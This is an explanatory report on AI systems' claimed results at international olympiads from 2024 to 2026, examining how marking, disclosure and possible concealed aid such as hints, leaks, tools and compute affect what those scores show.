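# AI systems at international olympiads: genuine reasoning or concealed aid, and how to tell

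## What is in dispute, and what would count as concealed aid?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students under 20 from more than 100 countries write proofs for six hard problems. Since July 2025, technology companies have reported that their AI systems score at or above that year's cut-off for a student's gold medal on the same problems, though no AI system has received an actual medal. No invigilator watched the systems work, so mathematicians and others have asked whether the systems found the proofs themselves or relied on human help, leaked solutions, outside tools or a great deal of undisclosed computing power.

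On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42. The research scientist Alexander Wei posted the announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. According to Wei, the model worked under the students' rules: two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, no tools and no internet. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof separately and then agreed on a score.

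Anyone with the training can check OpenAI's proofs for errors, because the company posted them, but outsiders cannot check the run that produced them. It took place on OpenAI's machines, the markers worked for OpenAI's evaluation and not for the IMO, and the company did not plan to release anything as strong for several months. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) called the approach behind the result unclear. Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later, with marks from IMO officials, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes the IMO's president cautioning that the organisation "cannot validate the methods". A year later the reported scores had reached a full 42, as Chen (2026) recorded in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, and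 it was still unclear what happened during the runs.

### Why a student's score is easy to trust

On each of the two exam days, students have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. They must submit proofs, and a correct answer without one earns little. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains that markers judge the rigour of the argument even when the problem asks for a number, and that they give partial credit sparingly.

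The safeguards start months before the exam. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, countries propose problems that no other competition has used, and a committee cuts the proposals to a confidential shortlist. The team leaders, who are often professional mathematicians, see the shortlist a few days before the exam and vote on the final six. The rules bar the leaders from any contact with their students from the time the leaders arrive until the end of the second paper. In Shanghai in 2026, the leaders stayed at a separate site.

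Leaders also check whether problems have already been published. *International Mathematical Olympiad 2010* (Smith, 2010), the diary of that year's British leader, describes how the jury (the assembled leaders) rejected two shortlisted problems for this reason, and another after a British colleague produced an American Mathematical Society paper containing the result.

Students may bring pens, rulers and compasses into the exam room, but not books, calculators, computers or phones. They may ask about the wording of a problem during the first half hour. In 2026, two members of one team were not allowed to leave the room at the same time.

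The next step is marking, called coordination. The jury approves a marking scheme before the contest. Afterwards, the team's leaders and the coordinators, who are mathematicians recruited by the host, read each script independently and meet to agree a score. A coordinator at the 2024 contest who writes as vEnhance repeats the joke that this is an "organized fight", with leaders for the defence and coordinators for the prosecution. If they cannot agree, the case goes to the problem's captain, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the whole jury.

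### What happens when a machine sits the paper

A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working at length before it answers. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes such systems as solving problems by breaking them into smaller steps.

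Test-time compute is the computing power a system uses while solving a problem, as opposed to during training. A system can use more of it by running one attempt for longer or many attempts in parallel. OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom Willison also quotes, said that the company's earlier model o1 thought for seconds and the olympiad model for hours. Google's system explored several approaches at once and combined them.

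The model may run inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that prompts the model, launches attempts, checks them and picks what to submit. So "the AI solved problem 3" can mean that a model wrote one answer, or that a scaffold called the same model a thousand times and submitted one answer.

Some systems write formal proofs in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six 2025 problems. Writing in Scientific American, the mathematician Emily Riehl values such proofs because the checking software rejects any argument with a gap, but she notes that people had to rewrite the questions for these systems, which then needed days. A formal proof establishes that an argument is correct, but not who found it or what resources the search took.

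### Five kinds of aid

Terence Tao, a mathematician and IMO gold medallist, responded to the 2025 results by imagining a team leader who relaxes the rules of the students' exam. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reprints his full list. The leader might allow days instead of hours, reword the problems, hand out textbooks and algebra software, let the six students confer, nudge them towards a good method, submit only the best of the six scripts, or quietly withdraw the team if no script is good enough. The students would still have written every solution, but Tao thought that a team which could not always manage bronze under normal exam conditions might reliably reach gold with some of these changes.

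Tao's changes fall under three of the headings below (human help, tools, and computing power with selection). Leaks and generous marking complete the list.

1. Human help during the run. Someone rewrites the problem into an easier form, suggests a method, or pulls the system off a dead end. Very little help can be enough. One commenter under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* would have called it cheating if the prompt for the fourth problem of 2025 had so much as contained the number 6, because the answer turns on multiples of 6.

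2. Earlier sight of the problems or solutions. The paper might leak before the exam, or the system might run after solutions have appeared online. A near-copy of the problem might also lie in the training data, which researchers call contamination.

3. Internet access and other tools. A search engine could find a solution, and a calculator or algebra package could do work that students must do by hand.

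4. Undisclosed computing power and selection among attempts. Producing n attempts and submitting the one that looks best goes by the name best-of-n. Riehl compares it to several students who work alone, then meet and hand in only the strongest script. Selection can also operate on whole entries, since a company with a poor result can keep quiet about it, while a student's zero goes on the public scoreboard.

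5. Lenient marking. A marker who lacks the IMO's confidential scheme, or who would like the result to be good, may forgive a gap that coordinators would penalise. In 2025 this mattered more than it might seem. The gold cut-off was 35 and both OpenAI and Google scored exactly 35, so the loss of a single point would have put either of them below gold.

### Forbidden aid and unreported aid

From here on, "concealed aid" means any help affecting a system's score that the rules forbid or the company's report leaves out. Forbidden help voids the score. If the rules allow the help but the report omits it, the score is still valid, but its meaning changes.

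*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* states that no formal agreement or regulation governed AI participation in 2025, so each company's run could only be judged against what the company said about it. OpenAI said that its model had no internet access, and a single web search would have made that statement false. Google disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on tackling IMO questions. Students could not take such material into the exam. But readers knew about it and could discount the score as they saw fit, so the aid was not concealed.

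Parallel attempts are hard to classify. Nobody had banned them, and many people think they are fair. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that they shouldn't be held against a machine, because a machine that can think along many lines at once in the exam can do so in real work too. That seems right about usefulness, but the reported result should still include the number of attempts, because 35 points from one attempt per problem and 35 points from the best of a thousand are different findings about the same model.

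By 2026 the conditions were more clearly defined. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company also known as RedNote, said that firms received the problems only after the students had finished, had to answer within a set period, and could not intervene while their systems worked, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). An engineer who typed in a hint would therefore be breaking a rule. InternetUA lists no limit on computing power or the number of attempts, so readers still depend on what companies choose to report about these. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) went further and published *Rules & Format* for a separate 2026 track for AI models, including requirements for entrants and a method of evaluation.

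In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer who helped mark that year's contest asked for much the same thing, a controlled setting in which an arbiter outside the companies sets public parameters. Such an arbiter could mostly settle the argument over parallel runs by capping the number of attempts or requiring companies to state it.

### A working test of reasoning

Even if a run was clean in every one of these respects, people may disagree about whether the system reasoned, because they mean very different things by the word and some will never apply it to a machine. A test that can be checked against evidence is more useful: a system reasons about a problem if it produces a correct argument, if the solution was not available to it, and if it can still produce correct arguments when the problem is changed.

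The first problem of 2025, for example, is to find how many of n different lines can be "sunny" if together they cover a triangular array of points with n points along each side. A line is sunny if it is not horizontal, vertical or parallel to the line x + y = 0. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every n ≥ 3.

If the third direction is dropped from the definition, diagonal lines parallel to x + y = 0 count as sunny too. One can then cover the first few columns with one vertical line each, and the smaller triangle that remains with one line along each of its diagonals. Any number of columns can be covered this way, so the number of sunny lines can be anything from 0 to n. A system that had stored the original solution might well answer "0, 1 or 3", while one that had followed the argument would see that the original restriction no longer applies. Because the altered problem is far easier than the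 original, failing it after solving the original would point strongly to recall.

The test deliberately places few limits on methods. In a December 2025 post, *I doubt that anything resembling genuine AGI is within reach*, Tao proposed the phrase "artificial general cleverness" for the ability to solve broad classes of problems by ad hoc means, including brute computation and tricks traceable to the training data. Solutions found by these means can pass. Olympiad students drill on old problems for years, and nobody denies that they reason when they use a familiar trick on an unfamiliar question. A system fails the test if it reproduces a solution that somebody else supplied.

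### How evidence separates the explanations

An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. In 2010, Smith reports, the olympiad jury disqualified the North Korean team after allegations that some of its students' solutions were exceptionally close to those in the official booklet. Such a close match is evidence that students had seen the booklet, because students who have seen a text will often reproduce it, while students working alone hardly ever will. Correct solutions alone would not have been evidence of this, since strong students write them without help.

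The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the chance of the observation under one explanation divided by its chance under the other, and it tells a reader how far to shift the odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here, "unaided" means that the system can reach its score under the stated conditions, and "aided" means that it cannot and that concealed aid made up the difference. A sealed run is a test in which a fixed system works on machines that the organiser controls, with no internet and no human contact. The reader starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1 between "unaided" and "aided". The chances in the table are invented for illustration.

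| Observation | Chance if unaided | Chance if aided | Likelihood ratio | Odds of "unaided" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports a gold-level score from a private run | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Outsider repeats the result | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 8 to 1 |
| Outsider tries and fails | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 2 to 9 |
| Sealed run on new problems succeeds | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | 40 to 1 |

A high private score doesn't change the probability that the system worked unaided, because a company would very likely report one whether its system was capable or relied on hidden help. If an outsider repeats the result, that probability rises from 50% to about 89%. It doesn't rise further because solutions may have reached the internet in the meantime, giving even a weak system some chance of success. Using new problems and a sealed machine prevents the system from drawing on those solutions.

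If the outsider's repetition and the sealed run both succeed, multiplying their ratios (8 × 40) gives odds of 320 to 1. Even a sceptic who started at 1 to 9 against the company would finish at about 36 to 1 in its favour, or 97%. Multiplying assumes that the two checks do not share a weakness. For example, if ten outsiders all test a system on problems with published solutions, their results are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

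A check is rarely equally good evidence against all five kinds of aid. In July 2026, about a week after the students' exam, InternetUA reported that the investor Deedy Das had given the new problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. By Das's account, each scored 42. This is substantial evidence against secret hints from company staff, because by his account they had no part in the runs. It is weaker evidence that the systems had not already seen the solutions, which could have been online by then, and the marking would still need a separate check.

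## What have AI systems scored at olympiads since 2024?

The best scores that AI developers reported on the IMO problems rose from 28 out of 42 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. However, the exam has six new problems each year, and its content varies so much that *IMO 2025* calls an exact comparison essentially impossible. The cut-off for a student's gold medal also changed, from 29 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and back to 29 in 2026. As a result, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, missed gold level by five points with a score of 30 in 2025, while the chip maker NVIDIA cleared it by one point with the same score in 2026.

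The students who sat the same paper are a better comparison. In 2025, 67 of the 630 contestants reached gold level, according to The Express Tribune, and five had full marks, according to Dawn (2025). Forty-six students scored exactly 35, the score that OpenAI and Google reported for their systems. In 2026, seven of 666 students had full marks, according to The Standard, which cites the official scoreboard. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a post by the coding assistant company Cline, gives that year's median total as 16 and the median on both the third and sixth problems as zero. So 35 points in 2025 matched roughly the top tenth of students already selected through national contests, and 42 points in 2026 matched the top hundredth.

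### 2024: four problems, with days to spend on each

Two specialised Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) completely. They scored 28 points, one below gold level (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules.

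The systems worked under very different conditions from the students. People first translated the problems into formal language. According to DeepMind's account, as Willison quotes it, the systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for others. Students have nine hours for the whole exam. Within that limit, the two systems would have scored at most 21 points, because at least one of their four solutions took far too long. DeepMind disclosed both the translation and the time, so neither counts as concealed aid.

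### 2025: from weak proofs to gold level

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that no language model writing proofs in ordinary English did well at first on the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with six proof problems. Its author had argued at the time that public models such as OpenAI's o3-mini already had much of what they needed for many of the problems, and could probably solve them with minor improvements. Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model that spends longer on hard questions, later solved one of those problems, and Google showed its USAMO performance in May. Epoch AI therefore attributed the IMO scores in July to the same latent ability.

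The partial success in May makes the jump from feeble proofs in March to gold level in July look much less odd, which gives less reason to suspect hidden help. At the next USAMO, in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 95%, or roughly 40 points out of 42. The two contests had different problems, so a change in difficulty may explain some of the improvement, but no plausible change would explain most of it.

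In July 2025 OpenAI's experimental model and Google's advanced version of Deep Think both solved problems 1 to 5 completely and scored zero on problem 6. Both worked in natural language, without tools or internet access, within the students' time limit. In the statement Willison reproduces, OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose training and more test-time compute, and said it had not used a narrow method built for the task. Google did prepare its model for mathematics, with training data on problem-solving and theorem-proving as well as the collection of solutions and the hints it disclosed. Google used a single model that read the problems without translation, whereas in 2024 it had needed two specialised systems, people to translate the problems, and days of computing.

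*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that only Google's score had official certification. According to Dawn, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points and said the markers had found most of the solutions easy to follow. People disputed how much such a certificate covers, and *IMO 2025* objects to the phrase "officially graded" altogether.

ByteDance scored its 30 points with Seed Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean. The system reached 35 with more time, so its score depended on how long it was allowed to run, much as DeepMind's had in 2024.

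The models available to the public that summer scored far lower. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on fresh competition problems, put them below 40% on the same IMO problems, or less than 17 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model available before the contest, made four attempts at each problem and submitted the best one. The gap between these scores and the 35 points reported for private systems gave outsiders a fair reason to want more evidence than a press release.

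Within months of the July 2025 results from OpenAI and Google, other groups also reported gold-level scores. Huang and Yang, whose work Moshkov and colleagues summarise, ran publicly available models in a scaffold that checked and revised their proofs, and reached gold level on the 2025 problems. In November the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek reported a gold-level score on IMO 2025 "with scaled test-time compute" (its paper, quoted in Willison, 2025) and a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Both groups worked after the solutions had come out, so their results are weaker evidence than those from July. But they make it hard to argue that OpenAI and Google must have relied on hidden human help, since others reached gold level with methods they described publicly.

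### 2026: full marks, and one official 30

The 2026 exam took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. The following week, two Chinese companies announced full marks, Huawei for its assistant Celia and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) for dots-note-3.0. RedNote said the organisers had marked its solutions. According to Chen, dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of three planned versions and was still in testing, and the company intended to release it for others to use.

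A release followed on 14 August, but outsiders cannot use it to repeat the official run. The public model, dots3-note Preview, has 280 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the 42 points came from a different branch of the model, running inside a company scaffold with tools. A score of, say, 25 from the public version would therefore not refute RedNote's claim, and a 42 would support it only indirectly.

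Less is known about Celia. 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* describes an agent system (a model that takes several steps and calls on other programs) built on Huawei's open model openPangu 2.0 Pro. The post is an anonymous repost of the announcement and weak evidence by itself, but it lists "tool collaboration" among the achievements. We therefore can't safely assume that either Chinese result came from a model working alone without tools, as the two 2025 results were supposed to.

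NVIDIA also entered officially, and its 30 points are the best-documented score of the year. Moshkov and colleagues report that their system worked in natural language, without tools or internet access, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Official markers gave four of its solutions full marks, but its attempts at the third and sixth problems earned only a single point apiece. The system generated hundreds of candidate proofs for a problem and used its own models to evaluate them. It had the four complete proofs ready within 76 minutes. NVIDIA published the submitted proofs, the specially trained models, the training data, the code and the computing costs.

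Before the official marks arrived, NVIDIA's checking models had estimated a total of about 32, which was two points too high because they gave credit on problems 3 and 6 that the human markers refused. The error is small, but NVIDIA's official score was only one point above gold level, and most of the year's other high scores relied on models as markers.

It is unclear whether Google or OpenAI entered officially in 2026. The Standard called Huawei and Xiaohongshu the first labs to announce scores and expected others to follow. OpenAI's models appear in the year's results, but other people ran them.

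### Scores from developers and outsiders

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the problems before releasing the model on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the test in more detail than is usual for a private run. The model had no tools or scaffold and could write at most 256,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. It produced four independent solutions to each problem. Three other models, two of them also Anthropic's, marked all 24 solutions and passed every one. They used a rubric that a model had written and staff had checked against published solutions. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

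Passing on all four attempts at all six problems is more informative than a single score of 42, because luck or selection of the best script is unlikely to explain it. Anthropic departed from its uniform procedure only when an attempt ran out of space, in which case it had the model try again at a lower effort setting. One of the solutions needed this. The exam was over and solutions were public when the model was tested, although Anthropic gives May 2026 as the model's knowledge cut-off.

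Outsiders had already started running their own tests. Deedy Das tested four systems, and all of them scored 42. Cline ran eight models and kept each one's best score on every problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41, and Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, scored 35. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller open-weights model with no special olympiad training, scored 30. Its best run cost 12 cents, excluding exploratory runs.

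These scores vary depending on who runs the test. Kimi K3 scored 42 points in Das's test and 35 in Cline's. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which presents a scaffold for long tasks, gives Fable 5 full marks, one point more than Cline did. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks from Cline, but it must have averaged at least two points less in OpenAI's own coding agent, since AutoFyn's scaffold raised its total by 2.0. AutoFyn's markers gave 7 for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof, which is harsher than the IMO's scale. The disagreement therefore probably comes partly from the marking and partly from chance.

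Among lower-scoring models, the tests agree fairly well. In AutoFyn's test, GLM 5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 21 with Cline and 20.7 with Z.ai's own agent. AutoFyn's scaffold raised the same model's score to 32.0, from well below gold level to above it. Apart from the strongest models, no model AutoFyn ran solved problem 3 in either agent setup, across eighteen runs. Problem 3 was also one of the two problems on which at least half the students scored zero.

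AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, instead produced Lean proofs of all six problems on the paper. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give the system a problem in plain language, and it translates the problem into Lean and develops the proof itself. Two years earlier, DeepMind had needed people to do the translation. The Lean checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, so the 42 points that Das recorded for AxiomProver represent six accepted proofs at seven points each. The score doesn't depend on a marker's leniency, provided that each Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

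| System | Date | Score (of 42) | Time allowed | Tools | Marker | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | July 2024 | 28 | Up to three days on a problem | Lean, geometry program | Mathematicians using IMO scoring rules | Proofs, later a paper |
| OpenAI experimental model | July 2025 | 35 | Two 4.5-hour sessions | None | Three former medallists, for OpenAI | Proofs |
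| Gemini Deep Think | July 2025 | 35 | Two 4.5-hour sessions | None | IMO coordinators | Proofs |
| dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | July 2026 | 42 | Limit set for AI entrants | Yes, in a company scaffold | IMO organisers, according to RedNote | Score; later a different version of the model |
| Celia (Huawei) | July 2026 | 42 | Limit set for AI entrants | Apparently yes | Unclear | Score |
| Nemotron system (NVIDIA) | July 2026 | 30 | Two 4.5-hour sessions | None | Official IMO markers | Proofs, models, data, code, computing used |
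| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 42 | No clock; 256,000 tokens an attempt | None | Three models; human experts for six solutions | Method and scores |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 (Cline's runs) | After the 2026 exam | 42, 41, 35 | Not stated | Only a tool for submitting | Two models, a third to settle disagreements | Records of the runs |
| AxiomProver | July 2026 | 42 (six Lean proofs) | Unclear | Lean | Lean's checker | Lean proofs |

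### Who had the first perfect score?

Chen credited RedNote with the first perfect score, while The Standard credited both Huawei and RedNote. RedNote itself made the narrower claim that no large language model had previously scored full marks "under the IMO's official judging process".

With that qualification, the claim is plausible. Google's officially marked entry scored 35 the year before, and NVIDIA's scored 30 in the same contest as RedNote. Huawei is the obvious rival. Which of the two was first depends on whether the organisers also marked Celia's solutions, and on whether one counts from the submission, the mark or the press release.

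Without the qualification, the question can hardly be answered. Companies that entered officially received the problems only after the students had finished, and by then anyone with access to a strong model could start too. Das's four scores of 42 came out at about the same time as the Chinese announcements. A private tester could have had a perfect set of proofs on the evening of 16 July and told nobody. That tester would have lacked the IMO's confidential marking scheme, and NVIDIA's experience suggests that a model used as a marker might have passed a flawed proof. AxiomProver avoids this problem because Lean checks its proofs, but IMO coordinators do not mark Lean files, so its perfect score of 42 is a conversion from the Lean results.

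The order matters very little for judging what AI systems could do in July 2026. In the weeks after the exam, several systems from different companies scored full marks or came within a point of them, and different markers graded their work.

### Physics and programming

*ScienceArena* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the theory paper from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO). The model scored 29.45 out of 30, slightly above the best student's theory score. This score excludes the laboratory exam, and the test took place well after the solutions were public. On the 2025 chemistry olympiad, the same model scored 48.95 out of 60, which is well within the gold range but below the winning student's 57.1.

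*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports scores of 30 out of 30 in physics theory and 97.2 out of 100 in chemistry at the 2026 contests. The system was a scaffold around GPT-5.6 that solves, reviews and verifies in separate sessions. It also solved all six IMO problems, using formal versions that Axiom Math had prepared.

Programming contests leave no room for lenient marking, because a computer runs each submitted program against hidden tests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives school students six tasks worth 100 points each, with partial credit and up to 50 submissions per task. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes running an NVIDIA system during IOI 2026, before the problems were public, under the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The system scored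 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best student scored 498.27.

The timing makes this result stronger evidence than most against leaked solutions, and hidden tests determined the score. But the IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings, so readers have to trust NVIDIA that nobody helped. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* later reported 600 out of 600 on the same tasks.

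In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours, and a problem counts as solved only if the program passes every test. Ficek and colleagues tested their models on the 12 problems of the 2025 World Finals, which they had excluded from the training data. Their larger model solved 9.6 on average after two rounds of attempts and corrections. The fourth-placed team, the last to win gold, solved nine, but it had only five hours and received a time penalty for each wrong submission on a problem it later solved. The model's run continued until it solved the problem or stopped improving.

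## Who marked the proofs, and what could the organisers check?

A computer can mark a programming contest by running each submitted program. Most of the IMO proofs from AI systems are in ordinary mathematical prose, so someone has to read and score them. In July 2025, AI companies and the volunteers who mark the IMO quarrelled over who should do this.

### The end of the 2025 contest

According to a March 2026 report in El País, the IMO invited six AI companies at a late stage. On 17 July 2025, the day after the second exam, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, emailed the coordinators to ask them to mark scripts from AI systems, but they refused.

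The request came at a busy time. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) describes marking a second-day problem at the 2024 contest. The scripts arrived in the afternoon and meetings with team leaders began the next morning, so vEnhance read from about 3 p.m. until 1 a.m.

Coordinators who wrote publicly about the affair had other complaints, including the lack of agreed rules for the companies. Raghavan, who volunteered as a problem setter and marker that year and wrote *IMO 2025*, was unhappy that the companies' announcements took press coverage away from the students.

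El País describes an agreement to keep AI results private for a week. OpenAI published its score on the evening of the closing ceremony, which Raghavan says was within an hour of the students receiving their medals. OpenAI's Noam Brown said an organiser had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over.

At the dinner that followed, employees of another AI company approached markers with laptops and asked them to mark its solutions then and there. Raghavan does not name the company, but El País identifies it as Google. Google announced its result on Monday 21 July, also well before a week had passed. AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) quotes the announcement, which included a statement from Dolinar confirming the 35 points.

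At a July 2025 committee meeting of the informatics olympiad, recorded in IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025), one member warned about the "immense backlash" at the IMO, where lack of transparency was among the main concerns. The committee had just learned that some AI companies had invitations to compete on site, which had come out of sponsorship talks that did not involve the committee. An organiser who seeks a company's money and also vouches for its score has an obvious conflict of interest, although the minutes concern only the informatics contest.

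### What "officially graded" meant

Google said that IMO coordinators had officially graded its solutions by the same criteria they use for students. Raghavan calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that a company that consults a couple of individual coordinators has not used a process that everyone in charge of the problems and the marking has endorsed.

The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) set out the ordinary process for marking contestants' proofs. Two coordinators attend each marking session, and up to two people, normally the leader and deputy leader, speak for the team. Both sides sign a form recording the agreed scores, and the jury later approves the scores of all contestants. To guard against home advantage, the leaders of the country that proposed the problem replace the host's coordinators for the host country's students.

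A company's script has no team leader to argue for it. It could lose points as a result, since a good leader sometimes persuades coordinators that they have misread a proof. More worryingly, a coordinator reading a laptop screen at a dinner cannot easily compare the script with hundreds of others or ask the problem's captain how strictly to treat a particular gap. It is unclear how many coordinators marked Google's final submission or how closely they followed the usual procedure.

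Dolinar and Raghavan disagree less than they seem to. Dolinar confirmed a score and reported that the markers found the solutions clear and precise. Raghavan objects to the label and to how the companies behaved, but does not point to a mistake in any of the proofs. One reader of OpenAI's posted solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 found them long-winded, and found that the one to problem 4 made no progress for a while, but thought each contained a valid proof.

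One marker thought much less of a script for problem 5, from a company that remains unnamed, and would have given it zero. We can't tell whether that company later claimed the points, and the marker could have misjudged the script in a single quick reading. If all the companies had entered under a rule that their marks would be published, an outsider could compare the successes with the failures.

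The official label matters less for proofs that are already public. vEnhance advises readers who know enough mathematics to work through the problems and solutions themselves instead of relying on headlines about medals. Anyone who finds a gap can point to the line where it occurs, whether or not a coordinator has passed the proof.

### What a mark certifies

A proof deserves seven points if it is complete and correct, whether a student, a model, or a professor helping the model wrote it. Scientific American quotes Dolinar as cautioning in 2025 that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including the amount of computing power used, any human involvement, and whether the results could be reproduced.

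His two statements are compatible, because the confirmation was about the written proofs and the caution was about how they were produced. Readers who saw only the confirmation could easily have thought it covered both.

The IMO has a separate process for checking how students produced their work. A chief invigilator directs the exam and then submits a report on its conduct, which the jury must approve. If coordinators suspect an irregularity while marking, they must tell the chief coordinator. Unless they and the chief coordinator are satisfied that there is no case to answer, the matter goes to the chair of the jury, who can set up a committee to investigate. The jury can then disqualify a student or a whole team. Contestants also swear an oath to respect the rules.

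Nobody wrote an invigilator's report on the AI systems in 2025. The IMO, quoted by AFP, said the companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems. So IMO coordinators gave Google its score of 35, but the description of the run came from Google. OpenAI described its own run and also chose the markers.

### Shanghai: clearer rules, but who enforced them?

The 2026 contest was better organised. Companies entered under stated conditions and sent their solutions to the organisers, and the announcements came later. Huawei announced its score on Wednesday 22 July, the day after the teams were due to leave Shanghai.

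The most detailed description of the procedure is in *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 网易. It reports the late release, time limit and ban on human intervention that RedNote described, and adds that the companies received the problems one day at a time and had to return their answers as PDF files. The model read the English text of the problems directly, and staff were there only to keep the system running. IMO markers from several countries then assessed the answers by the official standards. The article gives no source for these rules, and The Standard's only source for the ban is RedNote's own statement.

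The ban does not appear in the IMO's main rulebook. The IMO last updated its General Regulations on 16 July 2025, during that year's contest, and the Annual Regulations for Shanghai on 23 December 2025. Neither document has a clause on AI entrants. The Shanghai rules allow deputy leaders to sit the exam under conditions set by the host, without counting as participants in the contest. There is no equivalent rule for AI companies, so their terms must come from a separate document or correspondence. The IOAI, by contrast, published its rules for AI entrants.

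The organisers could check several of the reported conditions themselves. They decided when to release the problems, they could see when each PDF arrived, and they marked the proofs. A deadline limits how many hours a company can spend, but not how many machines it runs in that time.

To enforce the ban on human intervention, the organisers would have needed someone watching the company's staff, or a trustworthy record of everything that went into the system. None of the published accounts mentions an observer or an inspection of records. According to NetEase (网易), company staff operated the system during the run to keep it going. Only people in the room could have told whether the staff were restarting a stalled program or steering it.

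On the public evidence, the IMO had only the companies' word that they had followed the ban. That word was somewhat more credible than in 2025, because an employee who gave the system a hint would have been breaking an explicit condition of entry. That is harder to excuse than leaving a detail out of a blog post, and colleagues who knew could expose the company. But the IMO had no more direct knowledge of what happened on the companies' machines than it had the year before.

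Even the news of the marks reached the public mainly through the companies. 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), an article in the Chinese AI trade press, reports that RedNote's model received seven points for each of its six solutions, and illustrates the result with an image from a post by Qiao Chao, who leads post-training for the company's models. NVIDIA's official score of 30 likewise comes from NVIDIA's own paper. A false claim would be risky, because the organisers know the official marks and could contradict it. It would still be better if the IMO published the AI systems' marks itself, as it does for students.

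RedNote also posted its proof of problem 3, so mathematicians can read it without relying on anyone's mark. The problem is a game in which one player makes cuts and the other tries to limit the total length of wood he loses. 机器之心 cites Wang Qiantong, a gold medallist at China's national olympiad, as saying that human contestants usually turn it into a question about connections in a graph. The model instead used induction. It set up pieces of wood whose lengths shrink by a fixed factor, and showed that the same upper limit on the loss holds however the first player cuts.

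Wang admired the solution, but was chosen to comment on it for an article about RedNote's success, not to mark it as a coordinator would. The unusual method is more interesting as a test of the marking, because coordinators write their marking scheme before they see any scripts and so have to judge an unexpected proof from first principles.

### How coordinators settle on a score

vEnhance explains how a scheme comes about. First, all the coordinators for a problem try to solve it. They then discuss the possible solutions and decide what each kind of partial progress should earn. For a 2024 problem about a snail avoiding hidden monsters on a grid, the first draft took most of a day. The team had an unusual advantage there, because it could describe every possible optimal strategy mathematically and so knew roughly what a correct solution had to look like.

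The marking scheme for the snail problem had items labelled A to K, but only two of them, worth one point each, mattered for almost all scripts. Most students scored 0, 1 or 7. No disagreement over a score had to go to the jury in the whole 2024 contest.

Problem 3 of 2025 was less predictable. A function f on the positive integers is "bonza" if f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. Students had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function f and every positive integer n. A complete solution needs a proof that no bonza function exceeds the bound and an example showing that no smaller constant works.

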